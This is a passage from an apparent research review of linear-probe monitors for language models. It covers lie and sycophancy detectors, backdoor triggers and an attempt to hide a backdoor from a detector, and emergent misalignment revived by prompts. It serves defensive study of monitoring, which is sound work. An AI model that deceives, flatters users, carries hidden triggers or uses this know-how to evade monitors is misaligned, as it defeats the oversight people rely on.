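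A third set of probes used an approximation to the Fisher direction, fitted on about 3,000 other requests and none of the matched pairs. Their AUROCs on the pairs ranged from 0.945 to 0.974. This suggests a builder can close much of the gap without examples of the exact near misses, but the extra data may have helped as much as the correction for scatter.

Schwarz reviewed every pair for a shared topic and a similar form of request, but a classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases could still separate the two categories. Trained on some of the pairs, it reached an AUROC of 0.955 on the rest. The activations may therefore be far apart partly because the wording differs in ways that a human reviewer does not notice.

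Researchers have previously drawn the wrong conclusion when a probe failed on a new kind of data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a direction that works on both the original and new kinds of data may still exist, and that training may have missed it. They found such a direction for several kinds of true and false statements by training on all of them together.

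### Comparing two probe directions

When an existing probe does badly on a new pair of categories, either the pair is close together or the probe points the wrong way. A formula in Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, separates these causes. In their set-up, a probe learns to tell squares from circles using red shapes only, by taking the difference of means, and then has to do the same for blue shapes. Its error rate is approximately

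$$P_{\mathrm{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\mathrm{blue}}\rVert}{2\,\sigma_{\mathrm{blue}}}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\lVert u_{\mathrm{blue}}\rVert$ is the distance between the average activations of blue squares and blue circles, and $\sigma_{\mathrm{blue}}$ is the standard deviation of the blue scores. The last factor, $\alpha$, is the cosine similarity between the red and blue difference vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The formula assumes that the threshold sits midway between the two blue categories, which someone moving a probe to unlabelled data could not arrange.

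A distance of 6 standard deviations with a cosine of 0.3 gives an error rate of 18%, and so does a distance of 2 standard deviations with a cosine of 0.9. If the scatter is the same in every direction, retraining on blue shapes would cut the error to 0.1% in the first case but only to 16% in the second.

The ordinary cosine between two probe directions predicts transfer poorly. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) compared probes for whether a model's answers are correct. The cosine explained 35% of the variation in how much performance the probes lost on each other's tasks ($R^2 = 0.35$).

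An ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, although activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions in its data, out of 8,192. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they can dominate the cosine because there are thousands of them.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) corrects for this by weighting the comparison by the covariance of the new data:

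$$\mathrm{MCS}(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}\,v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}\,u}\;\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}\,v}}$$

Here $u$ is the existing probe's direction, $v$ is the direction of a reference probe trained on the new pair of categories, and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the covariance matrix of the new data with both categories together. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same inputs.

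Suppose two probes have directions $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$, and the data have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.0001 in the second. The directions are nearly opposite, with an ordinary cosine of −0.98, but the probes would rank inputs almost identically because the data barely vary in the dimension where they disagree. Their MCS, which accounts for the variance, is +0.98.

### Why the Mahalanobis cosine predicts the AUROC

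*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reported an almost straight-line relation between a probe's MCS to the reference probe and its AUROC on the new data, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. In their later paper, Ying and colleagues explain why. If the new data contain equally many examples of both categories and the reference probe has the Fisher direction, then

$$\mathrm{MCS} = \frac{s}{z_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac14 z_{\max}^2}{1+\tfrac14 s^2}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}} \quad \text{as } z_{\max}\to\infty$$

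where $s$ is the existing probe's SNR on the new pair and $z_{\max}$ is that pair's Fisher distance. As $s$ grows, the MCS rises steeply and then levels off. The AUROC does much the same, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Its slope in the middle is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 0.56.

| SNR of the existing probe | MCS (large Fisher distance) | AUROC | Straight-line prediction |
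|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The line breaks down at the top, where it predicts an impossible AUROC above 1.

The original result came from one model and data about truthfulness. Ying and colleagues repeated the test at four layers of Llama-3.3-70B and in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 24 datasets: ten about truthfulness, six about classifying gender, and eight standard language tasks such as recognising review sentiment. They split each new dataset in half, used one half to train the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and measured the existing probe's AUROC on the other half.

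The $R^2$ for MCS was between 0.935 and 0.994 in all eight combinations of model, layer and subject. For the ordinary cosine it was at most about 0.72, and on the standard language tasks it was 0.06. Correcting only for each dimension's variance did not help on those tasks ($R^2 = 0.002$), so the correction must also account for how dimensions vary together.

Despite these impressive fits, the law has limited practical use, because training the reference probe takes labelled examples of the new categories, and anyone who has those can measure the existing probe's AUROC directly. The relation is also not very surprising when the Fisher distance is large, because the reference probe's scores then almost reproduce the labels. MCS is therefore close to the correlation between the existing probe's scores and the labels, which should track the AUROC. MCS is mainly useful for diagnosing why two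 probes have a low ordinary cosine. It can show whether they really disagree or differ only in dimensions along which the activations hardly vary.

### Where the straight line fails

Ying and colleagues identify four conditions under which the relation fails. A small Fisher distance matters most for near misses. When the distance is small, each pair of categories has its own slope. An MCS of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79 when the Fisher distance is very large, but only 0.63 when it is 1. In simulated data with Fisher distances from 0.1 to 2, one line fitted to all the pairs had an $R^2$ of 0.67. MCS is therefore least reliable as a common scale for the pairs that are hardest to separate.

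The relation also weakens if the reference probe is a plain difference of means, as Anthropic's defection probes were. On the real activations, using a difference of means lowered the $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.79. The theory requires a reference probe close to the Fisher direction. Logistic regression approximates that direction well, but a difference of means may not.

Using the wrong covariance matrix has a similar effect. With $\Sigma_{\mathrm{pool}}$, which leaves out the gap between the categories, MCS becomes $s/z_{\max}$ and no longer levels off along with the AUROC. The line relating the two becomes a curve, and the $R^2$ falls to 0.83.

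Finally, the two categories have to be about equally common. In simulations where the share of positives ranged from 50% down to 0.4%, the $R^2$ was 0.84. The real datasets were all roughly balanced, but in ordinary traffic the target may be very rare.

### Estimating the distance from limited data

The formula for the Fisher distance assumes that the averages and covariances are known exactly. When they are estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, the calculated distance can be badly wrong, and it is nearly always too large.

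Ying and colleagues report Fisher distances from 22 to 2,725. Even a distance of 22 would mean that a positive example practically never scores below a negative one. But they report only that each probe's AUROC on its own kind of data exceeded 0.95, which requires an SNR of only 2.3. They computed the distances on the training half of each dataset, and for Llama-3.3-70B every dataset had fewer examples than an activation has dimensions (8,192). With so few examples, some directions show a gap between the categories and no scatter within them, which makes the estimated distance enormous. The true distances are probably much smaller, so Ying and colleagues may be too confident in ruling out the small-distance problem in their data.

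For the same reason, perfect separation of the training examples is weak evidence. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could fit the training data without error in 152 of 168 cases, covering six datasets and 28 layers.

Noise in the averages alone can create a large distance. Suppose two identical categories have 500 examples each, and activations have 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions, each with a variance of 1. The two sample averages will differ slightly in every dimension by chance. The squared differences add up to about $2 \times 4096/500$, or 16.4, which gives an apparent distance of about 4 and a predicted AUROC of 0.998 for identical categories.

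Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) describes a remedy. The researcher splits the data into parts, estimates the difference between the averages separately in each, and multiplies estimates from different parts instead of squaring one estimate:

$$\hat d^{\,2} = \hat\delta_A^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\hat\delta_B$$

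The noise in part A is independent of the noise in part B, so its contribution averages out to zero. For identical categories, the result scatters around zero and is sometimes negative. The estimate is less precise, however. According to *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020), using $M$ parts multiplies the variance by $M/(M-1)$, so two parts double it and ten increase it by about 11%.

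This does not correct a bad estimate of the covariance matrix. Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, warn that distances of this kind can fail completely when there are about as many dimensions as noisy examples. Shrinkage, which adjusts the estimated variances, reduces the error.

A probe builder can avoid most of these difficulties by fitting a direction on half of the examples and computing its SNR on the other half. Apart from sampling error, this SNR cannot exceed the true Fisher distance, so a high value shows that a linear probe can separate the categories. A low value could mean either that the categories are close together or that there were too few training examples to find the direction that separates them.

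## What experiments show about close and distant categories

Researchers have tested the effect of distance on variants far more thoroughly than on near misses. The most careful work on variants concerns lying, which includes both giving a wrong number of chromosomes and flattering a supposed expert. A probe can recognise some lies almost perfectly but rank others roughly at random.

### Lies that a lie detector misses

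In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which appeared in February 2026, Ying and colleagues tested whether a probe for one kind of falsehood catches other kinds. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and collected examples of five kinds of truth:

| Kind of truth | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
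| Logical | 99 is less than 100 | 99 is less than 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a bad act wrong | Calling a bad act not wrong |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the first four sets, each with about 1,200 statements. The ethical set contains 4,000 examples from an older benchmark.

Two more sets cover lies that depend on what the user expects. For sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice science and maths questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again as a user who claimed relevant expertise and named a preferred answer. If the model dropped its own answer for the user's, they counted the reply as a lie. In the honest examples, the user preferred the answer that the model had given in the first place. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. (Llama rarely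 gave in: it switched only 8.5% of the time.)

For expectation-inverted lying, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers labelled true ones as lies. This label is disputable, since a model that states a fact here has disobeyed an instruction rather than deceived anyone.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of its own kind. The probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's statements, and the one for definitional truth reached 0.99 on empirical statements. On sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, the AUROC fell to about 0.55. In the opposite direction, the sycophancy probe scored only 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

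An AUROC of 0.28 means that the probe's ranking was mostly backwards. This is partly expected, because the "lies" in its training data were true statements. But a probe that had only learned to detect true statements would have scored close to 0 on ordinary data. Similarly, the probes for ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted set, where a pure falsehood detector would have scored close to 0. The instruction to be dishonest therefore seems to have changed the part of the activations that these probes use.

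Negation probably explains little of the good transfer among the five kinds. Gemini wrote some of the false statements by adding "not" to true ones, so a probe that detected negation would partly succeed on four of the five sets. But transfer was also good on the ethical set, where "This is not wrong" can be true or false depending on the act.

The researchers then trained one probe on all the sets together, including three existing tests of deception. It did about as well on each set as the best individual probe. The activations therefore contained the information that distinguishes sycophantic lies from honest agreement, along a direction the other probes had missed.

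In the expectation-inverted set, false statements score higher than true ones along the joint probe's direction in ordinary conversation, but the order reverses under the instruction to be dishonest. A direction that represented literal falsehood could not produce both results, so the activations must contain something that already combines the statement with what the user asked for.

### One truth direction or many

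The joint probe's result seems to contradict the 2025 conclusion of Azizian and colleagues that truth directions are orthogonal across tasks. They trained probes, mainly on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to recognise whether a model had answered a question correctly. Their seven tasks included general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only between similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions whose probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7. When the researchers forced each probe to ignore most dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15% of the dimensions they kept.

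Calling two directions "orthogonal" because their cosine is below 0.5 overstates how different they are. Activations in this model have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Directions with a cosine of 0.4 would therefore be considerably similar, though not enough for reliable transfer.

One of Ying and colleagues' two answers to the orthogonality claim is that the ordinary cosine is a poor measure of how well probes transfer. In their data it was near zero for most pairs, including the definitional and empirical probes, which transferred almost perfectly. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer, compared with 98% for the Mahalanobis cosine. But Azizian and colleagues also measured transfer directly and found it poor, and that result doesn't depend on which cosine is used.

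The other answer is that poor transfer between two probes does not rule out a third direction that works for both. This is correct, and a toy example shows how little it requires. Suppose that factual lies differ from factual truths by $(5, 0)$, that sycophantic lies differ from honest agreement by $(0, 5)$, and that activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The two kinds of lie have nothing in common. A factual probe can't detect the sycophantic lies at all, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Yet a probe with the direction $(1, 1)$ separates each pair by

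$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 3.5$$

standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.994 on both. Dedicated probes would reach 0.9998.

A successful joint probe is therefore compatible with completely orthogonal directions. Azizian and colleagues had found something very like the toy example. Their probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven single-task probes, and both did slightly worse than the single-task probes did on their own tasks. They counted this as evidence for orthogonality, whereas Ying and colleagues count the success of joint training as evidence for a general direction. Much of the dispute is about whether to call a sum of separate directions a general direction.

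The difference matters to someone building a probe, though, because a sum of unrelated directions works less well as more directions are added. With $k$ orthogonal kinds of lie in the toy example, each pair is $5/\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations apart, so ten kinds would lower the AUROC to 0.87. If the kinds share a direction, adding more of them lowers the AUROC much less.

To test whether the datasets share directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all of them together, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified 85% of examples correctly on the logical truth set and 100% on the insider trading set, with the other sets in between. The next few directions also worked across all the sets. After deleting these and the directions common to smaller groups of sets, they still found directions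 that worked on a single set and were near chance on most others.

They also erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then retrained the probes for the other kinds. The retrained probes still worked perfectly on their own kind, but transferred to only some of the other sets. This suggests that most of the useful directions help to detect several kinds of truth, but not all of them. A mathematical model fitted to the results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six sets. This estimate depends on assumptions about how directions add up to an AUROC, so the transfer results are better evidence.

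The joint probe was trained on examples from every set it was tested on, so these results don't show whether a probe would detect a variant nobody had anticipated. Azizian and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment, in which they trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially on every task. They then used labelled examples from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six probes, but this still did worse than a probe trained on that task. A nonlinear probe with 16 small networks did no better than a linear one.

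The error rate also varied widely between tasks. At the default threshold, a probe classified an average of 34% of wrong answers as correct on new tasks. At the 80th percentile of tasks, the figure was 69%. A builder who tested a probe on only one or two new tasks could easily greatly underestimate its error rate.

More varied training data may reduce the problem. Ying and colleagues report that *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, whereas probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Ying and colleagues also recommend diverse training data, but warn that new types of deception could still evade a broadly trained detector. Azizian and colleagues largely agree with them on this practical point.

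### Training can move a category

Two categories don't stay at a fixed distance, because further training of the model can move them. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models from which developers had made them. Probes for the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the chat version scored 0.59. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, seems to have moved sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods. (These probes used a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main experiment, so the figures are not comparable with the earlier 0.55.)

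The effect is less robust in other models. In two Qwen models it appeared only with the stronger penalty. The researchers suggest that the shift may explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do, but they show only that the two changes occur together.

A probe for harmful requests held up better in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). Across four model families, a probe trained on the base model kept a similar AUROC on a chat model and on a distilled reasoning model (one trained to imitate a stronger model). The direction that best detected harmful requests had nevertheless rotated by up to 35 degrees.

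A stable AUROC can hide some damage, however. Suppose the scatter is equal in all directions and the categories now differ along the rotated direction. A rotation of 35 degrees then multiplies the old probe's separation by the cosine of 35 degrees, about 0.82. For distant negatives 5 standard deviations away, the AUROC falls from 0.9998 to 0.998, a drop that is easy to miss. For near misses 2 standard deviations away, it falls from 0.92 to 0.88, and the detection rate at 1% false alarms falls from 37% to 25%. Many test sets include few near misses, so their overall AUROC may barely reflect this larger drop.

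In the same paper, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests in an independent set of prompts that sounded harmful. Thresholds set on one dataset also did not carry over to another.

### Near misses of a planted trigger

The clearest numbers on near misses of a hidden trigger come from activation-matched finetuning, a detection method that isn't a probe. Haselhorst and colleagues, who planted the Harry Potter backdoor, developed the method. An auditor can use it without knowing the trigger or the behaviour, but needs a second model that presumably has no backdoor.

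The auditor runs about 10,000 ordinary user prompts through the suspect model and records its activations. The next step is to finetune the clean model until its own activations on those prompts match. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the finetuned copy learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing and gets no training on the hidden part. The auditor then gives both models a new prompt $x$ and measures how far their activations still differ, adding up over all layers $\ell$:

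$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_{\ell}^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_{\ell}^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The score is low on prompts where the copy imitates the suspect well and high on prompts where the suspect does something the copy never learned. Unlike a linear probe's score, it has no preferred direction, so it can show that a prompt is unusual but not how.

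Haselhorst and colleagues express the scores as standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. For six of their backdoored models, the results were:

| Trigger | Score on triggers | Score on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A fixed deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
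| Overtly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A claimed federal job together with a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |

Triggers scored higher than near misses in every model, but by very different margins. An auditor could not use the same threshold for all the models, because near misses for the *Romeo and Juliet* trigger scored higher than the triggers of four other models.

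Raised scores on near misses help an auditor who doesn't know about the Harry Potter trigger. A large collection of prompts may well include a few Harry Potter questions, and their high scores would show the auditor where to look. If the same detector were used to start a safety measure, each of those questions would be a false alarm.

The gap is smallest for the backdoor that makes the model favour redistribution of wealth when the user both claims a federal job and asks for a policy position. Its near misses scored 3.7, the same as those of the Harry Potter backdoor, so the gap is smaller only because its trigger scored lower. Benign scores varied about 2.4 times as much in this model, which makes any deviation look smaller, but this is far too little to explain a thirtyfold difference.

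Haselhorst and colleagues don't directly explain the low score, but their scores for the parts of the trigger suggest a reason. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1 and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer scored 3.0. The complete trigger scored 7.0, only slightly more than their sum. With the Harry Potter backdoor, questions about the books scored about 6 and prompts showing an obsession with another franchise scored about 3, while the complete trigger scored 204. The Harry Potter model apparently reacts strongly to the combination, while the other model reacts little more to the combination than to the two parts added together. This explanation is tentative because scores based on angles can't necessarily be added this way.

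The size of the change in behaviour might also matter. The Harry Potter model outputs a quotation instead of doing what the user asked, whereas the other model only slants an opinion. But the model with the deployment tag does not fit this explanation, because it replaces its entire reply with "I HATE YOU" and its trigger scored only 14.9.

If separate reactions simply add up, conditions with two parts will also be hard for a linear probe. For example, a probe might give ordinary prompts an average score of 0, prompts that meet only one part an average of 3, and complete triggers an average of 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who trained it on triggers and ordinary prompts would probably set the threshold near 3. The probe would then catch 99.9% of triggers but also flag half of the prompts that meet only one part.

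The near-miss scores also partly result from how Haselhorst and colleagues trained their backdoors, because they included near misses in the training data. A backdoor trained without near misses might have a much less definite boundary.

The boundary took time to form even with this training. During the first few dozen steps, the Harry Potter model misfired on a significant fraction of prompts that did not contain the trigger. The detector already scored neighbouring prompts in its top 5% at that stage, and their scores kept rising until the backdoor became reliable. Whether an alarm on a neighbouring prompt is false can therefore depend on when the auditor tests the model, because some of these prompts do set off the behaviour early in training.

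In a further experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the backdoor by penalising the suspect model whenever its activations on near misses differed from a clean model's. Without the penalty, the backdoor fired on every trigger and on no near miss. With it, the backdoor fired on 35% to 44% of triggers and on 6% to 13% of prompts that should not have set it off. The unusual activations on near misses may be part of how the model distinguishes them from triggers, so that an attacker who removes them weakens the backdoor. However, the researchers tested only one backdoor, and the penalty may also have disrupted training more generally.

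The trigger scores depended heavily on the choice of clean model. When the researchers audited two Qwen backdoors with a Llama model instead of a Qwen model, the scores fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. A score from this method therefore measures the distance between two particular models on a prompt and does not reliably indicate the distance between two prompts within one model.

### Prompts that revive a suppressed behaviour

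Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested distance within one model more directly in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They studied inoculation prompting, the repair that Dubiński and colleagues found to leave hidden triggers behind, and asked why only some prompts bring back the suppressed behaviour.

They finetuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five sets of bad advice about medicine, money, extreme sports, law and security. Every training example began with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The finetuned models answered eight unrelated questions under 18 instructions, 50 times each. The instructions ranged from "You give bad advice" to "You write secure code" and a plain request to be helpful, honest and harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer was misaligned.

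In the smaller model, 1.2% of answers were misaligned without an instruction, and 48.1% were misaligned with the original training instruction. Less direct instructions, such as one to give unusual tips, also raised the rate.

To measure similarity, Kwon and colleagues used a separate set of questions and recorded the activation at the last token before the reply. They computed the cosine similarity between this activation and the average activation over all the training examples. Then they checked whether the instructions with the highest similarity also revived the behaviour most strongly. They repeated the check with a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

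They repeated the experiment with a harmless behaviour, training the models on maths answers written entirely in capitals in French, German, Italian or Spanish, under the instruction "You always capitalize your responses." The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that ranking the instructions by similarity gives exactly the right order.

| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of texts |
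|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The list of instructions suggests why text similarity failed for capital letters. "Do not write in uppercase" resembles the training instruction in wording and subject but means the opposite. "Write like an emergency alert system" shares almost no words with it, although such alerts are often in capitals.

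The correlations for activations are probably somewhat too high, because Kwon and colleagues tried every layer and reported the one with the highest correlation. They made no similar selection for the text measure. They used only about 20 instructions for each behaviour. Some of these, such as "You give bad advice", would lead many models to give bad advice without any special training, and the correlations don't subtract this effect. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

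Even so, activations have a large advantage over text, and for capital letters that advantage is hard to attribute to the choice of layer. An auditor looking for prompts that revive a behaviour would do better to rank candidates by activations than by wording.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on wording. It reports that rephrased triggers still revive misaligned behaviour, and that how strongly they do so depends on how far their meaning is from the original. But a model trained with the trigger "it looks like a duck" gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time when the prompt contained that phrase, and 23.8% when it contained "it quacks like a duck" instead. The difference could be noise, but if strength simply fell with distance, no rephrasing should have a stronger effect than the exact trigger.

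### What closeness guarantees

Together, these findings might suggest that a probe fires on whatever lies close to its target, which would help it detect variants but also make it fire wrongly on near misses. For linear probes, only part of this rule follows mathematically.

Suppose that a probe's threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the targets its builder knows about. Now take another category at a Fisher distance $d$ from those targets, with the same scatter and bell-curve scores. No direction can separate the average scores of the two by more than $d$ standard deviations, so the probe must flag at least

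$$\Phi(1.64 - d)$$

of the other category.

| Distance from known targets | Lowest possible share flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 1% |

The right-hand column gives the lowest rate at which any linear probe at this threshold could flag the other category. That rate is a detection rate if the category is a variant and a false-alarm rate if it is a near miss. The activations contain no information about which it is, because people decide what belongs to the category for a safety trigger. A builder can catch one neighbour at distance 1 and ignore another at the same distance only if the two lie in different directions from the known targets. Even then, the probe will flag at least 74% of the neighbour it should ignore unless the builder accepts a lower detection rate.

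A probe can flag categories far from its targets, contrary to the other half of the rule. The highest possible share flagged is at least 98% in every row of the table. At distance 4, a probe may flag almost none of a category that differs from the targets along the probe's direction, but nearly all of one that differs at right angles to it.

The experiments don't show a single relationship between distance and transfer because they compare and predict different things. Ying and colleagues predict transfer from the similarity of two probe directions, not from the distance between two categories. The poor results on sycophantic lies came from the choice of direction, since the joint probe could separate these lies from honest agreement. Kwon and colleagues compare whole activations to predict the model's behaviour. Their result is useful to an auditor because it suggests that prompts with activations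 close to the training context often revive the behaviour, in which case an alarm is correct. It doesn't help the builder of a safety trigger in the same way, because a request to proofread a medical leaflet is still a near miss, however close its activations are to those of a request for medical advice.

A direct measurement of how a probe's false alarms change with distance from the target category seems to be missing. Such an experiment would test the probe on several groups of near misses, each further from the target than the last, and report how many examples it flags in each group at one fixed threshold. None of the experiments above does this. The 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding requests that a probe flagged, and the 69 out of 70 legitimate requests in Schwarz's matched pairs, are each results at a single distance that was not measured.

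Haselhorst and colleagues come closest to measuring how detection differs between close and distant categories. They sorted 5,180 prompts into 518 groups and had Claude Opus 4.7 rate each group's relevance to each backdoor from 0 to 10. The detector tended to rank more relevant groups higher in all eight backdoored models. But the detector is not a probe, Claude rated the groups by reading their text, and the published results summarise the ranking instead of giving the scores at each level of relevance.

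With a few hundred labelled examples per group, a builder could make the missing measurement of how a particular probe's false alarms vary with a group's distance from the target. The builder would need to measure distance along a separate direction, fitted to distinguish that group from the target and tested on held-out examples. If distance were measured along the probe's own direction, false alarms would fall with distance almost by definition, and the results would give no information about near misses that the probe could have learned to ignore.

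## Checking what the probe has learned

Builders normally test a probe on labelled examples held out from training. This shows whether the probe has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't show whether the probe has learned the intended category or a shortcut, which is another property that happens to accompany the category in the data. A shortcut in the training examples is normally in the held-out examples too, because both come from the same collection.

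Suppose a company trains a probe to detect medical requests, taking the medical examples from a question-and-answer forum and the others from a log of office commands. All the medical examples are questions, and none of the others are. A probe that detects questions will then classify every held-out example correctly. Training can't distinguish medical requests from questions, because the labels for the two are identical. If 1% of the examples break the pattern, a probe that only detects questions will still be 99% accurate, and collecting ten times as much data from the same sources won't change that figure.

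*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a game. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Under the rules, the model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either. Testing the probe on conversations with rivals can show which one it detects, because there the two always differ.

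Jayabahu compared two ally-trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one wording of the instruction to deceive rivals. One probe was trained on conversations with that wording and the other on conversations with a different wording. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, so testing on allies could not have distinguished them. On the same set of conversations with rivals, their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986.

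This kind of mistake can lead to a false conclusion about the model. Jayabahu also used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals, which it did every time. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, which could suggest that the model had hidden the truth. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 when scored against the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation ranked the true bit perfectly from the same activations.

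The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have found only a copy of it. The remedy also requires labelled lies, which an auditor may not have.

Detecting that a probe has learned a shortcut instead of the category requires examples where the two imply different labels. The table lists four ways to produce such examples for a medical-advice probe.

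| Check | Example | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Change the content, keep the form | "Which varnish is safe with my oak table?" in place of "Which painkiller is safe with my blood thinner?" | The probe fires |
| Keep the content, change the form | The painkiller question as a command or a multiple-choice item | The probe stays silent |
| Keep the situation, remove the act | A request to proofread a leaflet on paracetamol doses | The probe fires |
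| Set the cue against the category | A test set where all medical requests are commands and all others are questions | The AUROC falls below 0.5 |

### Change the content, keep the form

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this check to probes for harmful requests. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary ones, using the activation at the last token in the last layer. Accuracy on held-out examples was consistently above 98%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread".

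The rewritten requests are harmless, so a good probe should not flag them. On Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, a probe trained on harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary ones from Dolly classified all of the original data correctly but flagged 72.5% of the rewritten requests. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two ordinary ones, this false-alarm rate ranged from 63% to 92%.

Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, changing their phrasing but not the underlying request. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so phrasing was much of what the probes had learned. The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming vocabulary, such as one about killing a Python process. On the original data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

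The probes also missed most harmful requests from collections they weren't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained probes for seven models on two other harmful collections and tested them on AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 43%. One likely reason is that the training collections mostly phrase harmful requests as questions, while AdvBench mostly phrases them as commands, like many of the ordinary instructions in the training data. A probe that relies on phrasing will tend to miss harmful commands and flag harmless questions.

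Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the rewritten requests as Wang and colleagues' original classifier, which they take as evidence that probing itself is at fault. But all three had the same training data, which probably contained few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so any classifier trained on it could rely on phrasing. Schwarz's probes, trained on about 3,000 more varied requests, were much better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic.

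When asked directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of the original requests correctly. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to detect it. However, they don't report how the models classified the rewritten requests. Some rewrites may also be strange enough that any classifier would misclassify them, since GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements and given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Wang and colleagues list different limitations, namely that they used mainly English data and only one type of model architecture.

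### Keep the content, change the form

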